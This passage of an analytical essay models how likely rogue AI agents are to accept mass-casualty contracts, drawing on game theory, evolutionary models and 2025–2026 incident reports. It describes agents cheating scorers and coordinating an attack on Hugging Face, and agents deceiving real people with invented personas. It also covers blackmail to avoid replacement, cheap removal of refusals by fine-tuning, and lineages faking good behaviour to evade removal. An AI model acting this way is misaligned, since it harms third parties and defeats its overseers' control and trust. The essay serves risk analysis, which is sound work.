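Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which well-meaning agents reduce how often they act alone by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe several ways to do this.

Agents could share their evidence and reasoning before deciding. This might work among copies of one lineage that stay in touch. Unrelated agents may not know whom else the client has asked, and a seller that described the contract to strangers could expose itself. Sharing would also make the agents decide more alike, so a thousand similar agents would all refuse if their shared estimate of *q* were accurate, but all accept if it were far too low.

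An agent could instead correct its estimate without contacting anyone. It would estimate the job's danger as if every other agent had looked at it and refused, because its own decision matters only in that case. When the true values and the agents' errors in estimating them both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that an agent should act only on an estimate above 0.54 if there are two agents, and above 1 if there are four. This remedy suits rogue agents best, since even a selfish agent gains by avoiding a bad deal. But the agent needs some idea of how many others the client has asked, which the client has good reason to hide.

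The last possibility is to leave the decision to a group, for example by obeying existing laws or holding a majority vote. If most rogue agents would refuse the contract, a vote would reject it, but an agent that wanted the money could ignore the result. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which one of five countries wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They suggest that the others might exclude that country from the vote, which would be fairer but wouldn't stop it from going ahead.

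Every version depends on the agents least likely to cooperate. Suppose 990 of 1,000 independent agents adopt a rule of always refusing. If the ten holdouts are no different from the rest, each with a *p* of 0.001, the chance of an acceptance falls from 63 percent to 1 percent. If any agent that would have accepted is sure to be among the holdouts, the chance stays at 63 percent.

Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that human institutions usually keep the curse under control. For instance, countries negotiate treaties before anyone acts, and drug developers test a promising molecule many times before anyone sells it. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and names future AI as an example of all three. Rogue agents would have no such institutions unless they built their own.

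A critical essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, cites the original authors' admission that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. This objection is reasonable when the person acting alone is an inventor or a whistleblower, but it has little force here because helping with a massacre won't turn out to have been right.

People might not want rogue agents to get good at making group decisions. The 2013 paper gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could wreck it by withdrawing, and notes that society may be better off if the bosses find it hard to cooperate. A group of rogue agents that could make every member refuse a contract might also be able to organise resistance to being shut down.

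### Restraint as a weakest-link good

If one contract could bring a crackdown on every rogue agent, their safety is a public good, a benefit they all share whether or not they contribute to it. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that the incentive to contribute depends on how individual efforts combine. Often they add up. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution provides, as when each person maintains one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. Restraint among rogue agents follows the weakest-link rule, because 999 refusals don't prevent an attack if the thousandth agent accepts.

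Hirshleifer found that contributions tend to fall short by less under the weakest-link rule than when efforts add up, because nobody else can make up for a person who shirks. He used this to explain why people often behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed in experiments that people free-ride least under this rule.

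But the rule works much less well when members differ. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian considers a computer system whose reliability depends on the care that several people take. Each person benefits if the system works but bears the cost of their own care. Nobody has a reason to be more careful than the least careful person, so reliability depends on whoever has the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. For a rogue agent, the cost of restraint is the payment it turns down and the benefit is its continued existence, so an agent close to bankruptcy has a very low ratio. Varian shows that adding people who differ makes such a system less reliable, while adding identical people makes no difference. Likewise, a few unrelated agents might add danger even though a thousand exact copies of a cautious agent add none.

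The outcome also depends on what people expect others to do. In Varian's model, each person matches the others' care up to some personal limit, so it can be stable for everyone to be careful or for nobody to be. If people act in turn and can see what others have done, only the most careful of these outcomes remains. Harrison and Hirshleifer's players chose in turn, so their results are less reassuring about rogue agents that accept or refuse contracts in private. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg study weakest-link goods when people know only their own costs. They also find several stable outcomes, and even the best one is inefficient.

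Exposing a client follows the best-shot rule, because one report may be enough. If a client approached 1,000 agents and each had an independent 0.5 percent chance of reporting the offer, the chance of at least one report would be over 99 percent. But Hirshleifer found that this rule makes the shortfall in contributions worse. If reporting is burdensome or risky, each agent has a reason to leave it to another.

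## Where differences between agents come from

The number of separate chances a client has to find a willing rogue agent depends on why the agents differ. An inherited difference makes all the copies in a lineage willing or unwilling together, so the client gets only one chance with them. But a copy that differs because of its own history, or by luck, may accept a contract that otherwise identical copies refuse.

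### What copies inherit

An agent's base model is the neural network a developer produces by training on huge amounts of text. It determines most of what the agent knows and can do. Training one from scratch is very expensive, so many agents with different names and owners run on the same few base models.

Developers then fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on chosen examples or rewarding it for the behaviour they want. Most refusals come from this stage, so two agents built on the same base model can answer the same offer differently. Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while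 the original gave none. Someone who trained an agent for a shady but profitable trade might unknowingly make it more reckless about other work.

Some people remove refusals on purpose, most easily from open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) cut the refusal rate of one of Meta's Llama 2 models to about 1 percent on two standard tests with less than $200 of extra training. That model is now old and weak, but a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded. If rogue agents do include a group with a *p* close to 1 for terrible contracts, it would most likely come from models altered in this way.

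Even unaltered models differ in which requests they refuse. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, in July 2026, its staff wanted an AI model to help analyse the attack. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the guardrails of the leading American models got in the way, so they used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Their purpose was legitimate and the refusals were presumably mistakes, but a client seeking help with a mass-casualty attack would also go from a seller that refuses to one that doesn't.

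The person who releases an agent also gives it a goal, and copies of that agent normally start with the same goal. Two agents with identical weights may value survival very differently if one has to keep paying for a website as long as possible and the other has to raise $5,000 by Friday. A badly worded goal can also leave an agent with no acceptable way to succeed.

Finally, an agent might modify itself by retraining its own weights or rewriting its standing instructions. Only copies launched afterwards would inherit the change, so one lineage could split into a cautious branch and a reckless one. In Ånestrand's scenario, some of the destructive agents arise this way. This is the most speculative source of variation, because the agents that researchers have studied closely ran on models that their developers had trained.

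### What sets copies apart

Two copies with the same weights and goal begin to diverge as soon as they start work, because each keeps notes that affect its later decisions. A copy whose customers have cheated it may distrust a new client, and a copy that has committed several frauds without trouble may have a lower estimate of *q*. One copy may also have enough money left for a year of computing, while the other has enough for a week.

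Agents would differ by chance even if they had the same experiences. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Most picks make no difference, but over a task with thousands of steps, one early pick can lead an agent to read a different page or try a different plan, and its run may end up very different from another agent's.

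A client can therefore get a second chance by putting the same offer to a fresh copy of the agent that just refused.

### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

The largest natural experiment so far on how agents differ is the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models on a benchmark called ExploitGym, and launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some of them found a place to leave messages. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the records at OpenAI's offices for six days. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Almost all the agents whose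 motives they examined hoped to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could cheat on their tasks.

Seven hundred agents joined the attack, but the figures don't show that the other 500 refused. Wijk and colleagues looked separately at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90 percent joined, so at most about 53 stayed out. The other 450 or so non-participants had been on the board for less time or at other times. Many had probably stopped running before the attack grew, or arrived when it was nearly over.

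The investigators don't say how many of the 500 agents refused outright. They describe one that decided to stay out entirely because it judged the activity malicious. Another avoided steps that might have damaged running systems, but kept using credentials it had no right to. They found that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did, even though many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

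The share of willing agents depends on which agents one counts. It is over 90 percent among those that had plenty of time to join, about 58 percent among those that used the board, and at most a few percent among all the agents that OpenAI launched. Most of the launched agents never found the board, so they never faced the choice. Those that did find it usually had tasks they could not complete by the permitted method, and had gone looking for ways to cheat. The 90 percent rate is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would behave with a task it could finish.

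About 95 percent of the attackers ran on an internal research model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. Of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI found by searching for use of the board, 122 came from GPT-5.6 Sol. These rounded figures imply that roughly 30 percent of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined, compared with roughly 60 percent of the others. The investigators don't make this comparison, and part of the gap may reflect when each group was running. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so if the difference in willingness is real, it probably comes from training rather than size.

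### Twins with different amounts to lose

The transcripts also show agents weighing risks to themselves and deciding differently. Many had seen an answer to their task that they weren't supposed to have, and wrongly believed the scorer would fail them for it. Other agents then asked them to try experiments that could end their runs but would give the rest of the group useful information. One agent still had a very large budget for further work, and hesitated. It then reasoned, in a passage that Wijk and colleagues quote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent set up its own risky experiment but removed it minutes before finishing, because it estimated that the danger to its task outweighed the small benefit.

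The agent that thought it had already failed behaved much like the nearly bankrupt seller, which accepts because it has little left to lose. The comparison is loose, because these agents risked a passing score rather than their survival, and they acted for their peers rather than for payment. Still, agents running on the same one or two models made opposite decisions because their histories had left them with different amounts to lose. A rogue lineage could produce desperate sellers in the same way without any change to its weights.

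The agents also influenced one another. About 20 percent of those on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation then rose quickly to more than 90 percent. One agent acknowledged that the activity was outside its scope but went ahead, reasoning that its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

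Restraint could spread too. One agent was considering asking a real person for access to a dataset, but first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first one dropped it. So agents that can talk to each other may decide more alike than agents that can't, and a few early decisions may determine what the group does. Rogue agents dealing privately with a client would influence each other less in either direction.

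All these counts are approximate. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to search and classify it, and they warn that it made errors.

### Whether the agents only did what training rewarded

Some observers see little sign of independent recklessness and think the agents behaved as developers had rewarded them for behaving. OpenAI's account partly supports this view. According to a news article, CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company traced the behaviour to its research environment more than two months before the break-in, and called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Situational Intelligence's *The inside story on why OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), a short summary of the company's technical report, goes further, saying OpenAI had inadvertently trained the models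 to cheat and to communicate with each other. A researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, though the investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose.

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted literally but in a way the wisher never wanted.

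This explanation is probably right about the general tendency, but it doesn't explain the exceptions, since the agent that stayed out had presumably had the same training as others that joined. If recklessness comes from a mistake in training, it appears in every lineage built on that model. One company's mistake could then produce thousands of willing sellers at once, and correcting it could prevent as many. For contracts to kill, the sceptics' point is mildly reassuring, because a developer may accidentally reward cheating on a test but seems much less likely to accidentally reward help with a massacre.

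### Differences between models and between runs

The OpenAI agents shared a message board, so it is hard to separate their individual dispositions from the group's. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got a somewhat cleaner comparison the same month, again by accident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents on seven different models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's model, took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

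Counting actions exaggerates the difference between the models, because most of the 19 came from one sustained effort by one agent. Runs are a better unit. Both GPT-5.6 Sol actions happened in a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

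If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally likely to stray, and the runs were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol would account for at most one of the ten runs only about 2 percent of the time. So the gap is probably real. But the runs weren't fully independent, because one agent posted public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its task. The clean records of the other five models are even weaker evidence, because those models averaged only about nine runs each. A model that strayed as often as Mythos 5 would have no incidents in nine runs about 12 percent of the time.

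The more important result for a client may be that 34 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs stayed within bounds, so the same model acted differently from run to run when given much the same challenge.

AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, deliberately allowed internet access, and not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under those conditions. His criticism is fair, but all seven models had the same set-up and only two attacked real targets.

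Three successive OpenAI models behaved very differently in a simulation whose results AISI published in September 2026. The simulation touched no real systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope.

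These percentages reflect skill as well as willingness, because an agent that tries an attack and fails doesn't count as completing one. Part of the rise from GPT-5.5 to Astra may therefore come from greater ability. Astra was also more careful in one respect, since it often asked for permission first, which neither of the others ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. The main limitation the institute named is that a model may behave differently if it suspects it is in a simulation.

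If runs were independent, ten fresh starts would have a 97 percent chance of producing at least one completed attack with Astra and about a 48 percent chance with GPT-5.6 Sol. An ordinary commercial model can therefore vary enough between runs to make repeated asking worthwhile, at least for this kind of misconduct.

### No fixed ranking of models

The ranking of models by recklessness changes from test to test, which makes it hard to single out the reckless ones and concentrate on them. In AISI's figures on cheating in cybersecurity evaluations, which Axios reported in July, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, in 7.8 percent. The OpenAI model did worse in those evaluations, but Anthropic's Mythos 5 did much worse in the July incident. Every model that AISI tested for cheating attempted it at least some of the time.

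The results for Astra conflict more directly. OpenAI says that in its own tests Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, but AISI found the reverse in its simulation. Both may be true, because a model can be safer on average and still be more dangerous in one unusual situation. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a good result but tested many kinds of work, while AISI built its simulation around a particular failure it had already seen in other models.

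*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an older study from Anthropic, also found both differences and similarities between models. Lynch, Wright and colleagues put 16 models from several developers into fictional companies where they could read and send email. In the best-known scenario, a model read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. All these models are now out of date, and the researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other ways to avoid being replaced.

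In the AISI incident, agents deceived real people without a fictional plot to provoke them, but in far fewer runs than in that study. How often an agent misbehaves seems to depend at least as much on its situation as on who made it. A client planning a mass-casualty attack might therefore need to find the right circumstances or the right story as much as the right seller.

### The case for uniformity

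The blackmail figures can also support the opposite conclusion. Five companies on two continents trained those five models separately, yet all five models chose blackmail most of the time. If most rogue agents descended from a few such models, a client who asked a thousand of them might get the same answer from every one.

Research on shared errors supports the same conclusion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but the errors of the most accurate models were highly correlated even across companies. This is a reason to expect rogue agents to make similar errors about *q*, since they would be estimating the same unfamiliar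 risk from much the same training text.

Models built from the same base model may also pass traits to each other. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave one model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists picked up the preference, although the lists never mentioned owls. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

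A rogue agent might retrain itself on the output of its relatives (agents built on the same base model), which would be plentiful and easy to get. If the relatives are cautious, this might keep the lineage uniform and restrained. If one of them has turned reckless, its recklessness might spread through the lineage without any human or AI being able to see it in the data. A lineage built on a different base model would be largely safe from recklessness spreading this way.

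The argument that agents would behave alike is strongest for those that run on unaltered models from the major companies. Such agents would share a trained refusal, which is probably firmest for requests to help with mass killing. The argument is much weaker for a population that includes fine-tuned and deliberately altered versions, because these can share a base model and still differ in whether they refuse. Agents with the same base can also differ by chance. Mythos 5 was a single model, and its runs still divided 34 to 9.

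A group of similar agents can still be dangerous. The agents on OpenAI's message board were mostly copies of one model, and over 90 percent of those with enough time to join the attack did so.

### Killing for pay

None of these studies measured whether an agent would help kill people for money. The OpenAI agents were trying to pass a test, and the AISI agents were trying to solve a challenge. Nobody offered either group payment, and all of them ran on machines that humans controlled. The scope that Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI did not include whether the Hugging Face attackers would have done something more harmful. The Decoder lists that question among those METR wants independent investigators to be able to answer after such incidents.

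Two results come closer. In one scenario in *Agentic Misalignment*, an executive was trapped in a room with a failing oxygen supply, and a model could cancel the alert that would have saved him. Most of the models did so in at least some runs. But the victim was one fictional man who threatened the model's position, and the researchers called the set-up extremely contrived. More recently, OpenAI has said that Astra, when working as an agent, handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including requests to help plan violent attacks. Those requests are the relevant kind, but the claim comes from the model's developer, the model still has its safety training, and the people asking for help don't offer to pay an agent that needs the money.

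Using 29.2 percent, or any other figure in this section, as *p* in the formulas would therefore be a mistake. Developers train models much harder against helping with mass killing than against exceeding the scope of a software task, so an unaltered model's *p* for a contract to help with mass killing is probably far lower than these figures, though it could be far higher for a version with its refusals removed.

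A researcher could get closer to the missing number by making the same fictional offer to many runs of many models and varying the payment and the agent's remaining funds. The answers would still need careful interpretation, because models may act differently when they think they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs where it stated the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those where it stated it was being tested.

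## What competition between lineages favours

Even an accurate count of the rogue agents willing to take dangerous contracts would soon go out of date, because the agents that earn the most can launch the most copies. If taking such contracts affects income, recklessness could become more or less common without any individual agent changing its behaviour.

This process is natural selection, and it requires inherited differences that affect how many copies a lineage leaves. Weights, goals and standing instructions pass from copy to copy, so selection can act on them. It can't act on temporary desperation, because copies that an agent launches after it recovers won't inherit the desperation. Selection can occur even if the agents don't want to multiply, as long as some lineages leave more copies than others.

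### A cautious type and a reckless type

Suppose a rogue population contains two types of lineage. Cautious lineages turn down risky jobs and grow by 10 percent a generation, a generation being the time agents need to earn the money for a new round of copies. Reckless lineages take the risky jobs and earn enough to grow by 15 percent, but defenders remove a share *d* of them each generation. The reckless type then grows by a factor of

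1.15(1 − *d*).

If *d* is 8 percent, the factor is 1.058, so the reckless type grows by 5.8 percent while the cautious type grows by 10 percent, and the reckless share of the population falls. If *d* is 3 percent, the factor is about 1.116 and the reckless type spreads. The two types grow equally fast when 1.15(1 − *d*) equals 1.10, at a removal rate of about 4.3 percent.

A falling share doesn't mean a falling number, though. Suppose the population starts with 9,900 cautious agents and 100 reckless ones. After 50 generations there are about 1.16 million cautious agents, and the number of reckless agents depends on the removal rate:

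| Removed each generation | Growth of reckless type | Reckless agents after 50 generations | Reckless share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | +11.6% | about 23,600 | 2.0% |
| 8% | +5.8% | about 1,700 | 0.14% |
| 15% | −2.3% | about 30 | 0.003% |

If defenders remove 8 percent of reckless agents each generation, the reckless share of the population falls to about a seventh of what it was, but the number of reckless agents rises to nearly seventeen times what it was, so a client who needs only one seller is better off. To make the number fall, defenders would have to remove more than 13 percent each generation, three times the break-even rate. The share can fall while the number rises only as long as the whole population is growing. Once there is no more online work to support new agents, a type that loses share also loses members.

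This result depends on the reckless type's five extra points of growth, which nobody has measured. *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a forum post about agents that cover their own computing costs, suggests that agents without legal or ethical guardrails might earn more, for instance through scams and ransomware. A commenter replies that independent agents would struggle even in crime, because cartels and intelligence agencies could run their own agents more cheaply. These are only opinions, but the commenter's point matters because if crime pays independent agents no better than honest work, any removal will shrink the reckless share.

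Selection of this strength would also be slow. At 3 percent removal, the ratio of reckless to cautious agents rises by 1.4 percent a generation. A reckless type that starts at 1 percent of the population needs about 330 generations to reach half, which is more than six years if a generation takes a week. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), a mathematical comparison of ways AI could evolve, finds that selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the favoured behaviour starts out rare. Adaptation is faster when agents learn effectively and pass on what they learn. For example, an agent that noticed fraud paid well could rewrite its own instructions that day.

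### Recklessness that selection opposes

If cautious lineages kept producing reckless copies, for example through careless retraining, recklessness would persist even if defenders removed enough reckless agents to make it unprofitable.

Let *m* be the fraction of cautious copies that turn reckless each generation, and let *s* be the fraction by which recklessness reduces an agent's growth compared with a cautious agent's. If *x* is the reckless share, new changes add about *m* to it each generation and selection takes away about *sx*. The share stops changing when the two are equal, so it settles near

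*x* = *m*/*s*.

With *m* at 0.001 and *s* at 0.05, the reckless share is 2 percent, or 200 agents in a population of 10,000. About ten cautious copies turn reckless in each generation. This offsets selection, which shrinks reckless lines by 5 percent a generation relative to the rest, or about ten agents out of 200. In the two-type model with 8 percent removal, *s* is about 0.038 and the share settles at 2.6 percent. The formula holds only if *m* is smaller than *s*. If cautious copies turn reckless faster than selection can remove them, the cautious type eventually disappears, even though it is more profitable.

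Doubling the disadvantage of recklessness only halves the share of reckless agents, to 1 percent. Cutting *m* to a tenth instead reduces the share to 0.2 percent, which still leaves 20 agents. The reckless agents would also come from many separate accidents, so they would be less likely than 200 copies of one reckless ancestor to give a client the same answer.

Ånestrand's account of a lasting destructive fringe has the same structure, but his figure of 3 percent is close to the 2 percent here only by coincidence, because both rest on invented numbers.

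### Contracts too rare to matter to selection

Clients who want mass casualties are so rare that selection could hardly act on agents' willingness to work for them, so it would be a mistake to assume that those 200 agents would sell help with a massacre.

The earlier offer of $100,000 would pay for 1,000 new copies at $100 each. If one agent in a million receives such an offer in each generation, willingness to accept adds an average of 0.001 copies per agent, or a tenth of a percentage point of growth, before accounting for the danger. At that rate, the ratio of willing agents to unwilling ones would take about 700 generations to double. In a population of 10,000, one such offer would arrive about every hundred generations, so luck would affect how common willingness became far more than selection would.

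Willingness to help with a massacre would therefore have to spread as a side effect of a trait that earns money more often, such as a general appetite for risky work. How many agents with that appetite would also help with a massacre is unknown. If all 200 reckless agents would accept the contract, a client who reached 50 agents at random would have a 64 percent chance of finding one that would take it. If only one in a hundred of the reckless agents would accept, and no cautious agent would, the chance would be 1 percent.

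There is some reason to expect that lineages that commit petty crime will become more willing to help with mass killing, since Betley and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code also made it hostile on unrelated questions. But a trained refusal to help with mass killing could still last for many generations. Selection wouldn't strengthen that refusal, because an agent that almost never gets such an offer gains almost nothing by refusing.

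### A market that selected for wrong answers

Selection can change a trait that nobody pays for. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers and subtracting the results. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

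In one market, the researchers fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, they charged agents 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) written and nothing for wrong answers. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one whose prompt was a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no memory, and nobody told them the payment rules or that they could go bankrupt, so they couldn't have planned around the market.

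Over ten runs, average accuracy in the market with fines rose from 37 to 94 percent. In the market that charged for tokens, it fell from 37 to 10 percent, while the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160. Nothing in that market rewarded wrong answers, but agents that saved money by writing less also skipped the working they needed to get the problem right. Prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" spread. At the end, the average agent was still spending 160 units to earn 100, so the pressure to write less remained.

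The researchers also ran a neutral control, in which nobody earned or paid anything. Each round, they replaced two randomly chosen agents with rewritten versions of randomly chosen parents. Accuracy drifted up from 38 to 67 percent. With only ten runs, this rise wasn't statistically significant, but it may mean that rewriting tended to make prompts more thorough. Rewriting, rather than selection, may therefore explain part of the improvement in the market with fines. The collapse in the token market is stronger evidence of selection, because it went against this drift. The control also suggests a risk for rogue lineages, because agents that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions may become more cautious or more reckless even if the market favours neither.

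Competition also reduced the number of lineages. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, all the final agents descended from one founder, which never happened in the control. A harsh market could likewise leave a client with fewer unrelated sellers to ask, though agents of the same lineage would still differ because their prompts had been rewritten.

This experiment differs greatly from a population of rogue agents. The researchers did all the copying and removing, the agents ran on a company's model, and none of them could refuse a job or lose anything it valued. Every new agent had a rewritten prompt, whereas a rogue agent could copy itself exactly. The researchers also chose the task because the link between writing more and calculating better was already well known. Nobody has shown a similar link between eagerness to commit fraud and willingness to help kill people.

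### Training models to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a more obviously harmful trait, dishonesty. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete at selling products, winning votes and attracting readers on social media. For the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for a real product from Amazon, and 20 simulated customers, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. Afterwards, each trained model competed with its original version on products it hadn't seen, and a further model checked the pitches for false claims.

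With the comments included, the trained Llama model won about 56 percent of its sales contests. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The same training helped Qwen win about 57.5 percent of its social media contests, while the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. The prompts had told the models to stay truthful. People chose the trained Llama model's sales text over the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

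Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm that El and Zou examined, but winning and misleading didn't always increase together. Llama's social media posts won more readers after training, yet the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent. Training Qwen only on winning sales pitches brought almost no commercial gain, as it won barely more than half its contests against the original model, but misrepresentation rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent.

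El and Zou's models didn't have to pay for copies of themselves and couldn't go bankrupt, and people trained them. Sellers also faced no penalty for false pitches. This corresponds to a removal rate of zero in the two-type model, and at that rate the reckless type always spreads if it earns more. The experiment supports the idea that competing for customers can make sellers slightly less honest when nobody punishes lying. It didn't test work that could get the seller destroyed.

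Pilgrim and colleagues describe other experiments with mixed results. Ying and colleagues let agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions, and agents that misrepresented their abilities won more work. Vallinder and Hughes ran a donation game for ten generations, keeping the top half of the agents each time. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those built on GPT-4o, so the effect of competition can depend on the underlying model.

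### Exact copies and guarded aims

Rogue agents would have at least one defence against drifting into recklessness that living things lack, because a computer can copy a file without error. A lineage that only copied itself, and never retrained, would have an *m* close to zero, so nothing would replace the reckless agents that defenders removed. At 8 percent removal, the reckless agents' share would halve about every 18 generations.

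However, exact copying preserves whatever it copies, including recklessness. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors. An AI's fitness in this model is the amount of computing power that humans give its descendants. Fitness may fall over time, even to zero, because a successor can be very different from its designer. But if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a locked copy, one that keeps producing copies like itself, fitness converges on the highest value any descendant can reach.

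For rogue agents, the market and the defenders would take the place of the human decision in Harris's model. Exact copying keeps the type with the advantage from being diluted, which is the cautious type if defenders remove 8 percent of reckless agents and the reckless type if they remove only 3 percent.

An agent with an open-ended goal also has a reason to guard that goal. A copy whose goal changed would stop working towards the original one and might compete for the same jobs. The agent could refuse to retrain itself, or check that each new copy matched the old one. Bacteria can't do this, so biological estimates of how quickly lineages change may be too high for agents that guard their goals. Again, a reckless agent could do this just as well as a cautious one.

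Agents that never switched models would fall behind, though, as their rivals moved to better ones, and after a few years they might not find work. Earning a living could then conflict with guarding their aims, because a new model might change how an agent treats a terrible offer as well as how well it codes. The agent might have no reliable way to find out beforehand, since traits can pass through training data without leaving any visible sign.

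### Removing the most harmful agents first

Defenders would presumably go after the most harmful agents first, so removal would hold back the most dangerous kinds of recklessness the most. If removal halved the most dangerous type each generation relative to the others, with *m* still at 0.001, that type would settle at 0.2 percent of the population, or 20 agents in 10,000.

A seller that would help with a massacre has usually not done so yet. Before the contract, it may look like any other agent that writes code or commits fraud. Unless defenders use stings to test willingness, they mostly have to act on crimes they can see. That would help against mass-casualty contracts only to the extent that the agents committing those crimes are also the ones that would take such contracts.

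Severe punishment can also favour agents that hide. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares AI lineages that serve humans with "self-directed" lineages, which use everything they earn to make more copies. Humans restrict the growth of any lineage they judge to be self-directed, but they misjudge one lineage in ten. In the paper's example, serving humans reduces a lineage's growth by 10 percent, and convincingly faking good behaviour reduces it by 15 percent.

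Lineages that genuinely serve humans grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. At 10 percent, the openly self-directed lineage grows fastest. At 90 percent, lineages that fake service do, because they never suffer the penalty, while genuine ones sometimes suffer it by mistake. These numbers are all assumptions, but the same mechanism would apply to rogue agents. If defenders often mistook cautious agents for reckless ones, harsher removal could leave behind reckless agents that looked cautious.

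### A shock that hits every lineage

The cases so far involve the removal of individual agents. The same model of AI lineages also includes shocks that hit all agents at once, such as a failure of shared infrastructure or a coordinated shutdown. After such a shock, AI systems need someone to restore them, and humans may prefer to restore those that served them.

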